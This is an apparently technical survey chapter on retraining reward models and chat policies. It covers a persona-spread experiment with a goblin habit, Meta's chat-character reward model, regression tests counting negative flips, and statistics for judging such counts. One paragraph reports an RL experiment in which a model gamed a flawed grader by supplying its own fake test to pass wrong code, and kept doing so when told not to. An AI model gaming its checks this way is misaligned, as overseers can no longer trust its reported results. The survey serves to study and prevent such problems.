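In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that partly substitutes for the missing ablation. They fine-tuned small language models on replies that all mentioned a goblin, always under the same system prompt, and then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and under others. The table gives some of the results.

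| Training | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Under a distinctive persona (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then under a distinctive persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Under "You are a helpful assistant", with a penalty for drift under the default prompt | 61.0% | 4.5% |
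| Under "You are a helpful assistant", with replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |

A habit learned under the generic prompt spread widely, while one learned under a distinctive persona hardly spread. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a shared default persona influences a model's behavior under every prompt. In their explanation, training under a prompt close to that default changes the shared persona, while training under a very different prompt mostly changes behavior under that prompt. Across four habits and 15 training prompts, habits tended to stay more confined when the training prompt's internal representation was further from the default's, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

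This complicates OpenAI's account. One of the prompts in the experiments was the opening sentence of the real Nerdy prompt, and the goblin habit learned under it stayed largely confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between the training prompt and the others. If OpenAI's models worked the same way, Nerdy training alone should not have spread the habit so far. The third row of the table may explain the difference. Once a model had learned the habit with no system prompt, further training under a persona strengthened it nearly everywhere. Goblins that entered OpenAI's general training data through the feedback loop could have taught its models the habit outside the Nerdy persona, and further Nerdy training could then have strengthened it more widely. This is a guess, because the experiments used supervised training on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while OpenAI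 was using reinforcement learning on much larger ones.

The same researchers ran one reinforcement learning experiment, using programming problems rather than goblins. They trained a model under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. The grader had a flaw that let the model supply its own fake test and get full marks for a wrong solution. After training, the model did this in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. So a behavior rewarded under one prompt can spread to others in reinforcement learning too, and an instruction against it may not stop it.

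The drift penalty and replay, in the last two rows of the table, are the most useful methods for prevention. The drift penalty penalizes differences between the new model and the old one under the default prompt, where the new habit is unwanted. Replay mixes earlier data, or outputs recreated from an earlier model, into new training. Here the researchers mixed in the original model's replies under the default prompt. Either method cut the spread to about a tenth of its former size without weakening the habit where it was wanted. In the programming experiment, a drift penalty under the default prompt reduced the cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The usual drift penalty, which applies under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating, but the model lost much of that gain.

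### Testing the settings a reward was not meant for

A developer that adds a reward for one setting will usually test that setting. For Nerdy, the test would check whether replies were playful, and mentioning goblins might well have helped them pass. To detect the spread, the developer has to compare the old and new models in the settings that were supposed to stay the same. The change there may be tiny in absolute terms, so the comparison needs thousands of responses and should look at the ratio between the two models' rates as well as the difference. Personalities similar to the new one are a good place to start, because mentions of goblins increased much more under Quirky than under Professional.

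The comparison also requires knowing what to measure. OpenAI added "goblin" to its check because a researcher happened to notice the word. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay about the case, points out that a noun is easy to search for, whereas a reward might also change things that are harder to find, such as how often a model uses a tool, how it formats answers or how confident it sounds. The essay argues that such leaks are probably much more common than the known cases. Nobody has measured how common they are, but the goblins were unusually easy to find.

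A developer can find some of these changes without knowing what to look for, by counting every word, formatting choice and tool call in the two models' responses to the same prompts and having a person review the largest relative changes. A 175% increase in "goblin" would probably appear near the top of the list. Subtler changes, such as a different way of framing an ambiguous question, would still require someone to read the responses side by side.

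## Meta's chat characters: retraining the reward model on all data, old and new

OpenAI described how its chatbots behaved in the flattery and goblin cases but published few scores from the rewards behind that behavior. Meta has published more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models that Meta built for the AI characters people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It also reports tests of four generations of a reward model on the data that earlier generations had learned from. These tests are the main evidence that a reward model in a real product can keep learning new preferences without large losses on the old ones.

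### How each version is made

Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the spring of 2025. The goal was engagement, which the company measures by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage. Neither measures whether the replies are good for anyone, so "better" below means better at increasing engagement.

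Each version goes through the same cycle:

1. Meta collects conversations with the current model, both from the public and from internal testers, and filters them for privacy and safety.
2. Trained annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. For "static" pairs they read a finished conversation, and for "interactive" pairs they chat with the character themselves.
3. Meta trains the reward model, a Bradley-Terry model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on these preference pairs.
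4. It trains a new chat model on example replies that the reward model helped to select, then on a small set of preference pairs, and finally by reinforcement learning.
5. It tests the candidates offline and compares the chosen one with the current model in a week-long A/B test.

Meta also trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions, but used them only to help select example replies. Meta found these models too easy to exploit as a direct reward, partly because people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

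In the third step, Meta trains the reward model on every earlier batch of preference pairs plus the newest one. Meta took a similar approach for *Llama 2* (2023), gathering over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. For the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained the reward model on all the preference data available in each round, but used only the latest batches to train the chatbot directly on preference pairs.

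Meta used the new batches for the chat characters partly to teach the reward model new preferences. It collected preferences about when a character should generate an image, a feature it launched in September 2024. It also found that the reward model favored English replies to people writing in Hindi, and gathered extra preference pairs to correct this.

### What the reward model kept

The table shows each reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in a batch that it ranked the way the annotators did. All dates are in 2024, and each model was trained on all batches up to its own date.

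| Type of pair | Reward model | Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Sept. 23 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| Static | Oct. 18 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| Static | Nov. 18 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| Static | Dec. 29 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |
| Interactive | Sept. 23 | 0.608 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| Interactive | Oct. 18 | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.510 | 0.521 |
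| Interactive | Nov. 18 | 0.645 | 0.624 | 0.628 | 0.546 |
| Interactive | Dec. 29 | 0.644 | 0.631 | 0.648 | 0.669 |

Accuracy on the first static batch was 0.725, 0.715, 0.732 and 0.742 across the four models. Accuracy on the newest static batch rose from 0.619 to 0.742 once the model had trained on it. Each batch contained something new for the reward model to learn, since its accuracy on interactive pairs it had not yet trained on was close to chance.

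The table contains 12 cases in which a new model was tested on a batch that its predecessor had already learned. Accuracy rose in eight and fell in four. The largest drop was on the October interactive batch, from 0.644 to 0.624, and the next model recovered only part of it. This two-point drop may be noise. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, it would take about 2,000 test pairs to distinguish the drop from chance, and Nie and colleagues don't give the batch sizes. Even if the drop is real, it is too small to resemble catastrophic forgetting.

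### What batch averages can hide

Accuracy can stay stable despite many negative flips. The last reward model still misranks 25.8% of the first static batch. In principle, the first model could have ranked all of those pairs correctly, in which case more than a third of its correct rankings would have been lost while the average rose. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, negative flips would make up 0.725 × 0.258, or about 19%, of all pairs. The true figure is probably well below that, because the models share a starting point and much of their data, but it could still be well above zero. On the October interactive batch, negative flips must make up at least 2% of all pairs. Meta could compute the exact numbers from the models' rankings of individual pairs, which it has not published.

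Noisy labels can hide losses too. Suppose a random share e of the test labels is wrong. A model whose true accuracy is a then appears to have an accuracy of

(1 − e) · a + e · (1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e) · a,

so every real change shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 20% of the labels wrong, a five-point loss looks like a three-point loss.

An experiment at Meta suggests that test labels from single annotators can hide changes in a reward model's accuracy. Three annotators labeled the same pairs from user traffic. Training on agreed labels raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed. But the same model's accuracy stayed at 59.0% on a test set with one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, so that test set didn't show the improvement. A real loss could be equally hard to see. Nie and colleagues don't say how many annotators labeled each pair in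 the four batches.

### Why the batches did not conflict

Nie and colleagues attribute the reward model's stability to consistent annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. New labels then add information about what annotators prefer without contradicting the old ones. This is plausible, but Meta reports no comparison with a reward model trained only on the latest batch, or on batches labeled under conflicting guidelines, so the results don't show how much of the stability comes from consistent labels and how much from keeping the old data.

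*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining a small reward model and training a policy. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters. It scored policies highest when the small model was trained on all the data so far. Scores were lower when the small model was trained on only the latest batch, or on a sample from all the batches that kept the dataset the same size. The larger model's preferences stayed fixed, so old and new labels were consistent by design. The paper also measured the policy's quality, not the reward model's accuracy on old pairs, so its result supports cumulative retraining in general more than it explains Meta's table.

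Adding more data does not always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrained a reward model on a growing collection of preference pairs. With careful checking, including reversing labels that looked wrong, the model's average benchmark score rose from 73.0 to 83.0 over eight rounds. Without checking, it rose only from 70.0 to 72.2. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets together scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. The datasets differ in quality and in what their labelers were asked to reward, so conflict between them is only one possible reason for the lower score.

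### When a new concept contradicts old labels

Guidelines are easy to keep consistent when a new concept covers new ground, such as image generation, but harder when it changes the right answer to old cases. Suppose raters compared an emoji-filled reply with a plain one 1,000 times and chose the emojis 900 times. The Bradley-Terry gap that best fits these labels is ln(900/100), or about 2.2 points in favor of emojis. The developer then decides that characters should use fewer emojis and collects 500 new labels, all for the plain reply. Retraining on all the labels gives a gap of ln(900/600), or about 0.4. The reward model still scores the emoji-filled reply higher, against the current guidelines, and the developer would need 800 new labels in total to reach a tie.

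Cumulative retraining can therefore preserve outdated judgments. It gives old and new labels equal weight, so when they conflict, the reward model learns the judgment with more labels.

With more than two possible replies, the result can be a compromise that isn't the best reply under either set of guidelines. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders answers by how often they win against the alternatives on average. The version of the guidelines is missing in this way unless the developer includes it in the input.

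Suppose there are four replies: one full of emojis, one plain, one witty with a single emoji, and a duller version of the witty one. From best to worst, the old guidelines rank them emoji-filled, witty, dull, plain, and the new ones rank them plain, witty, dull, emoji-filled. With equal numbers of labels from each, the witty reply wins two thirds of its comparisons, the plain and emoji-filled replies half, and the dull one a third. The witty reply comes first although neither set of guidelines ranks it first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a general tendency to favor consensus answers over polarizing ones. This may be fine for emojis, but with a safety rule it could give a half-compliant answer the highest score.

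Random disagreement among annotators is much less of a problem than a change of guidelines, because random conflicts tend to cancel out, while a change of guidelines pushes every affected label the same way. In Meta's experiment with three annotators, a reward model trained on all their labels, including the conflicting ones, reached 70.6% on the test pairs they agreed on, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on agreed labels. A developer who changes the guidelines should relabel or remove the old pairs affected and keep the rest.

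Meta did once change its guidelines in a way that resembles the example. After its characters began to overuse emojis in late 2024, it adjusted the guidelines and the mix of training data for the next three versions. The December batch may contain some labels made under the new guidelines, and the reward model trained on it kept its accuracy on older batches. But Meta doesn't report separate results for pairs that differ mainly in their emojis, where a conflict would appear.

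### Version 12

The chat models improved less smoothly than the reward model. For each new version, Meta calculated a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts for which the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's. It calculated this rate separately for prompts from the public and from internal testers. The table shows these rates beside the A/B test results.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
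|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12, which Meta released on November 25, 2024, had the highest win rate on user prompts, 70.7%, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points), and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which reinforcement learning pushed the policy toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

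A week before that release, Meta had added the November batch to its reward model. The new model was more accurate than the previous one on three of the four earlier sets of pairs in the first table. Meta doesn't say which reward model it used to train Version 12, but the reward model retained its earlier learning well in the same few months that the policy failed. The old batches contain replies from earlier policies, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how accurately the reward model scored Version 12's new kinds of reply.

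Afterward, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. According to Nie and colleagues, Versions 13 to 15 stayed below the limit and engagement recovered. But by their own figures, Version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts, and it was one of the most successful versions. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between the two rates looks like a more useful warning than the limit. It was 27 points for Version 12 and at most 11 for any other version, although one failure is very little evidence for a rule.

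Collecting more data does not entirely remove overoptimization. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, some remained after four rounds under every design they tried. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor had difficulty recovering, while those that restarted from the original model each round were the most robust. Meta says it trains its chat models starting from Llama 3.1, which may be why Version 12 did no lasting damage.

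### Changes the reward model could not reveal

The emoji problem was partly independent of the reward model. Nie and colleagues report a spike in emoji use at Versions 11 and 12, although their detailed figures show emojis in 15.9% and 16.7% of replies, less than the 20.2% for Version 10. In a separate experiment, they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward may also have favored a bubbly tone that tends to come with emojis.

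The policy also did worse at skills that the annotators weren't judging. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 66.6% on MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, against 86.0% for Meta's baseline Llama model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 50.5% against 68.0%. Meta had used a form of replay to protect such skills, mixing Llama's own training data into the earlier training stages, but this did not prevent the gap.

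The baseline's scores match those that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives for the version of Llama that Meta had already fine-tuned as a general assistant, so the comparison is between two differently trained chatbots. The 86.0% also comes from a variant of MBPP with no worked examples in the prompt, while Meta's chat team labels its test as using three. Differences between the tests may therefore account for part of the 19-point gap.

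Comparing scores between chat versions avoids the problem with the baseline and shows that the losses did not all follow the same pattern. MATH recovered to 58.7% by Version 14. But MBPP rose to 70.0% in Version 8, then fell to 59.2% in Version 12 and 55.8% in Version 14, even as engagement grew. Meta's preference pairs came from social conversations, so retesting the reward model on old batches would not have revealed the decline in programming.

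## Comparing model versions answer by answer: regression tests and their limits

Meta published average accuracies, which don't show how many verdicts each new reward model got wrong that the previous one got right. A developer can count these with a regression test, which runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares the results one by one. In ordinary software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually points to a bug. Learned models need a looser standard, because retraining almost always makes a few correct answers wrong, even when no change was intended.

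### From image classifiers to language models

Work on this problem in image classifiers goes back to Yan and colleagues. In one experiment, they trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Both versions were right just under 70% of the time, but 6.44% of all test images were negative flips, meaning the first version classified them correctly and the second did not.

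Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in text classifiers built on the language model BERT. On four tasks, retraining with a different random seed caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of all cases. In recognizing duplicate questions, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by only 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.82% of all cases. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) studied models that turn a request to a voice assistant into a structured command. After an upgrade to a larger model, a quarter of the new model's errors were on requests that the old one had handled correctly.

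In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended the measurements to language models that generate text. They fine-tuned an old and a new model on the same task and compared their answers. The table shows some of their results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Update | Test | Accuracy, old to new | Flips, share of all cases | Flips, share of cases the old model got right |
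|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% to 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% to 29.9% | 11.6% | 43.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% to 48.2% | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4% to 30.0% | 2.0% | 58.9% |

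Echterhoff and colleagues concluded that smaller gains in accuracy came with more flips, and the fourth column shows this pattern. Part of the reason is that a weak old model has few right answers to lose. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and its successor got more than half of those wrong. On both tests, the update from Phi 1 lost a larger share of the old model's right answers than the update from Phi 1.5 did, despite its larger gain in accuracy. Still, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy on HellaSwag, yet Llama 2 got about one in seven of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly wrong.

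### Capping the number of broken answers

Keeping the old model avoids every flip, but then nothing improves. Xie and colleagues therefore wrote the update as an optimization problem with a limit:

minimize the loss on the new task, subject to NFR(old, new) ≤ ε.

Here NFR is the negative flip rate, as a share of all cases in a chosen set, and ε is the highest rate the developer will accept. Xie and colleagues began with ε = 0 but relaxed it because that limit is very hard to satisfy in training.

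Even the relaxed limit is hard to train against. Most small changes to a model's parameters flip no answers at all, so the flip count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The usual substitute is a penalty that changes smoothly:

loss on the new task + λ · (distance between the old and new predictions).

Training a model to match another model's predictions in this way is called distillation. For a reward model, the distance could be measured between the old and new Bradley-Terry probabilities for the same pair, which would leave harmless shifts in the scores unpenalized. The penalty doesn't guarantee any particular ε, so the developer has to count the flips after training and, if there are too many, train again with a larger λ.

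In the ImageNet experiment, Yan and colleagues used distillation with extra weight on the images that the old classifier got right. Flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, and the error rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher than without distillation. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training reduced flips only to 5.72%, and on a collection of wildlife photographs it increased them from 7.77% to 11.07%.

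Distillation is less dependable on text. Xie and colleagues retrained BERT on seven tasks, and distillation lowered the average flip rate from 4.31% to 2.99% of all cases but raised it on two of the tasks. *MUSCLE* varies the method by training the new model to match the old one wherever the new model predicts the next word wrongly, and to match the ordinary update wherever it predicts correctly. For Llama 2 on HellaSwag, this cut flips by 40% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, so some of the reduction may reflect fewer errors overall. It achieved little when the old model was poor. For Phi 1.5 on GSM8K, flips fell by only 2% and accuracy dropped three points. Distillation adds no computation when the finished model runs, but the old model has to be available during training, and the new model can learn its mistakes.

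An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models. Their accidental errors differ and partly cancel out, so two ensembles disagree less than two single models do. When Yan and colleagues made both the old and the new classifier an ensemble, flips fell to 1.70%, but the new version had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. Xie and colleagues found that ensembles did better than distillation when only the random seed changed, but worse when the new model was a larger BERT. A reward model may have to score millions of outputs in one training run, so multiplying the compute for each one is a serious drawback.

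Weight interpolation is cheaper. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned the old model on all the data, old and new, and then averaged the two sets of weights:

θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new.

A larger α keeps more of the old model's behavior. The developer can adjust α after training, and the interpolated model takes no more compute to run than a single model. On requests to a banking assistant, retraining from scratch on additional data broke 3.0% of all cases. Starting from the old model reduced this to 1.6%, and interpolation reduced it to 0.8%, with accuracy of 85.5% against 86.2%. Interpolation only works if the two models' weights are close. A model retrained from scratch ends up in a different region of weight space, and averaging its weights with the old model's produces an inaccurate model.

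Schumann and colleagues also added new categories, which is closer to adding a concept. When a voice assistant went from 47 kinds of request to 60, interpolation cut flips from 3.2% to 1.4% but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. When a news classifier went from three topics to four, interpolation did not improve on retraining from scratch. The old model was not trained on the new categories, so moving toward its weights soon erases what the update was meant to teach.

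### Predicting which answers will break

If developers could tell in advance which answers an update will break, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to predict this in six updates of open language models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two tests each in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

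Some of Sheng and Lu's signals come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the versions, such as likelihood drift, their term for how much more likely the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. They checked whether each signal improved on predicting flips from the new model's confidence alone. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen flip is rated riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

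Confidence was usually enough on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. It scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, the larger multiple-choice test. Likelihood drift and a related comparison of the two models' word probabilities helped most often in programming. They also helped in three of five updates on harder mathematics. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best single signal.

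A developer can't assume that an update will preserve the answers the old model gave with high confidence. On MMLU-Pro, updates tended to break answers that the old model was already unsure of. Its lack of confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 as a predictor of which answers would break in the five updates between comparable models. On HumanEval, a small programming test, the range was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing.

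These figures cover only the cases that the old model got right, and identifying those requires correct labels. Without labels, the figure for the new model's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong. The figure for likelihood drift fell less in some programming updates, for instance from 0.80 to 0.76.

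Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In one update tested on GSM8K, picking those cases by confidence caught 40.0% of the flips, and picking them by comparing versions caught 26.7%. In an update of Google's Gemma tested on HumanEval, confidence caught none, while the comparison caught 29.4% and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. That was the only clear net gain among the three examples they discuss, and it amounts to three more right answers on a test of 164 problems. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployed system would probably do worse.

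A reward model's choice between two responses resembles an answer to a multiple-choice question, so the gap between its two scores may be a fair guide to which choices are likely to change when the model is updated. Nobody seems to have tested this. For cases with known labels, a developer can run both versions and count the choices that changed.

### Adding a behavior within a loss budget

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, applied a cap on lost correct answers when adding a realistic new behavior to a model. The model had 3 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions about images. Zhang wanted it to choose "none of the above" when a question had no valid answer, without getting questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

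The method, ReFrain, leaves the original model unchanged. A simple classifier uses the model's output probabilities to score how answerable each question looks. If the score falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Zhang uses separate images to set the threshold as strictly as possible while keeping the share of lost correct answers within ε. ReFrain can change a correct answer only to "none of the above", and it can't correct the model's mistakes on answerable questions.

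The table compares methods on 5,626 answerable questions, of which the original model had 87.2% right, and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, ε = 0 | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, ε = 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP, fine-tuning with an added image-text signal | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
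| Ordinary fine-tuning on abstention | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's classifier at its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |

CLIP-UP's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 points because 41 corrected answers partly offset 62 newly wrong ones. Ordinary fine-tuning was much better at abstaining than ReFrain, but it introduced new errors on 2.5% of all answerable questions. Whether the better abstention justifies those errors depends on how much users rely on the old answers.

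An earlier round of training had taught the model 57 of its right answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, it lost 34 of these (60%), compared with about 2% of its other right answers. If reward models behave similarly, the most recently added concept needs the closest monitoring during the next update. But this result comes from one model and one training run, and the 57 questions involved only 28 groups of related images.

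ReFrain caps losses only on the calibration images, so losses on new images can exceed the cap. With ε set to 1%, it lost correct answers on 1.24% of the test questions. With ε = 0, it lost none in the main test, but it lost two in one model and four in another when Zhang applied it to models that hadn't had the earlier round of training. On a fresh set of science diagrams, both settings in the table kept every correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning lost only four of 912 there and corrected five, so the number of correct answers it loses varies a lot with the questions.

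### Flips in reward models themselves

None of these experiments used a reward model. No one seems to have published a count of negative flips between a reward model and its retrained successor, so the direct evidence consists of one study of corrections to reward models and some comparisons of models trained in parallel.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied four reward models that reversed correct verdicts after changes that should not have mattered. The experimenters created paraphrases by finding the words that most affected the score, having GPT-4o reword them, and repeating this until the verdict flipped. They also added phrases such as a warning that the better answer might be harmful. To repair the verdicts, they froze each reward model and trained a small correction to its score. Ideally, the correction would be zero on every unaltered pair, but they had to relax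 this requirement into a penalty on nonzero corrections, just as Xie and colleagues had relaxed their flip limit into a penalty.

The experiment used only pairs that the reward model had originally ranked correctly, so the share it ranked wrongly after the correction is a negative flip rate among those pairs. It ranged from 0% to 14.8%, depending on the reward model, the dataset and the kind of change. For one strong model, the correction for paraphrases made 6.2% of the correct verdicts wrong on a set of safety comparisons and fixed 20.5% of the reversed ones. The model's average on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, rose from 87.0% to 87.1%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the new errors.

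Comparisons of reward models trained in parallel suggest how much they differ even when no new concept is added. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. Two models built on language models pretrained with different random seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models trained on the same data gave the same answers very different scores. Some of those differences could leave the ranking of answers unchanged, since the study measured the variance of scores and did not count how often preferences reversed.

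*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict rule against flips for a different kind of reward, a collection of programmed checks and written criteria for an office task. The system accepts a repair to the reward only if it fixes at least one failure, leaves no test case undecided and preserves every correct judgment. Language models supply the labels that define a correct judgment, so the rule protects judgments that match mistaken labels as strictly as those that match good ones. The rule also covers only the cases collected so far, and the system may rebuild the reward between rounds without applying it.

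### Choosing the protected set

For a trained reward model, the developer first has to choose the protected set. Grouping its pairs by concept, such as honesty, brevity or refusals, makes a large loss in one group visible even when the average loss is small. If 20 of 1,000 protected pairs flip, the overall rate is 2%, but if all 20 are among 100 pairs about honesty, the rate for that group is 20%.

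The developer should choose pairs whose labels the new concept leaves unchanged, and keep those pairs out of training. Some should contain recent outputs of the policy, because Meta's old batches did not reveal the problem with Version 12. The spread of the goblin habit showed that pairs from nearby settings are useful too. Even a careful set has gaps, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that tests of retained skills can miss damage to skills that nobody tested.

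### How much the counts can prove

The example in the first section had 80 positive and 60 negative flips among 1,000 pairs. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 860 pairs on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the update made no overall difference to accuracy, each of the other 140 should be equally likely to flip either way. The statistic is

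(80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 400 / 140 ≈ 2.86,

which gives a p-value of about 0.09. An imbalance at least this large would occur about 9% of the time by chance, so the two-point gain is not firmly established.

McNemar's test can't determine whether 60 broken verdicts are acceptable. With 300 flips in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though the update had broken the verdicts on 30% of all pairs. To estimate how many flips the new concept caused, the developer needs a control, such as a reward model retrained on the old data alone with a new random seed.

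Suppose this control breaks 45 pairs, and 25 of them are among the 60 that the update broke. Then 35 pairs broke only under the update and 20 only under the control. The same test now gives (35 − 20)² / 55 ≈ 4.09, with a p-value of about 0.04. This is some evidence that the update did extra damage, but it compares only two trained models. Repeating both training runs with several seeds would show whether the difference comes from the concept or from the seeds.

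Even when a test finds no flips, the true flip rate may be above zero. Suppose the old model got 300 independent cases right and the new one gets them all right too. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be almost 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no flips. Doing this for each of ten concepts would take 30,000 pairs. The cases also have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one prompt don't count as ten cases. For this reason, Zhang calculated ReFrain's guarantee from groups of related images.

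When many concepts are tested at the usual 5% level, about one undamaged concept in 20 will look damaged by chance. Requiring stronger evidence from each test corrects for this but makes real damage easier to miss. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) made 18 comparisons between neighboring versions or sizes of language models that act as judges, and only two differences remained significant after such a correction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether five updates to essay-scoring models left their agreement scores equivalent, and none passed. The studies used different models and data, but they show how much depends on whether a test requires proof of a difference or proof of equivalence. For a protected concept, it is safer to require evidence that the flip rate is below ε than to approve any update without proven damage.

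### Verdicts that were never stable

Some verdicts change even without an update. An ordinary reward model gives the same text practically the same score every time, but a language model that writes a judgment may not. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a judge's flip rate as the share of runs that differ from its most common verdict, so a judge that picks the same answer in eight runs out of ten has a flip rate of 20%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two fixed judges ten times on each comparison and found average flip rates between 2.9% and 7.6%.

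A developer who uses such a judge as the reward should run the old version twice and subtract the disagreement between those runs from the disagreement between the old and new versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the outputs that three judges ranked in their top 30% changed by 12 to 35 percentage points more after a version change than after a repeat run. For single cases, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) divides the change in a model's success rate on each case by the expected measurement error of that change, and treats a ratio above 1.96 as a reliable change. This requires running every case repeatedly, and *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) used 50 runs per question.

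Repeat runs don't help with an ordinary reward model, but paraphrases can serve the same purpose. The developer could write a few rewordings of each protected pair in advance and check whether the old model ranks the answers the same way each time. If the ranking already reverses on two out of five rewordings, a reversal after the update is weak evidence of forgetting. Choosing the rewordings in advance is important because a search like the one in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows that a ranking can be reversed, but not how often ordinary wording would reverse it. The developer should count the unstable pairs separately, since a policy in training could learn to exploit them.

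### Training a policy as the final check

As discussed in the first section, tests of a reward model are not enough to predict how a policy trained with it will behave. *Helping or Herding?* found that the policy becomes highly tuned to the reward model used to train it, and that disagreement between reward models grows as training continues.

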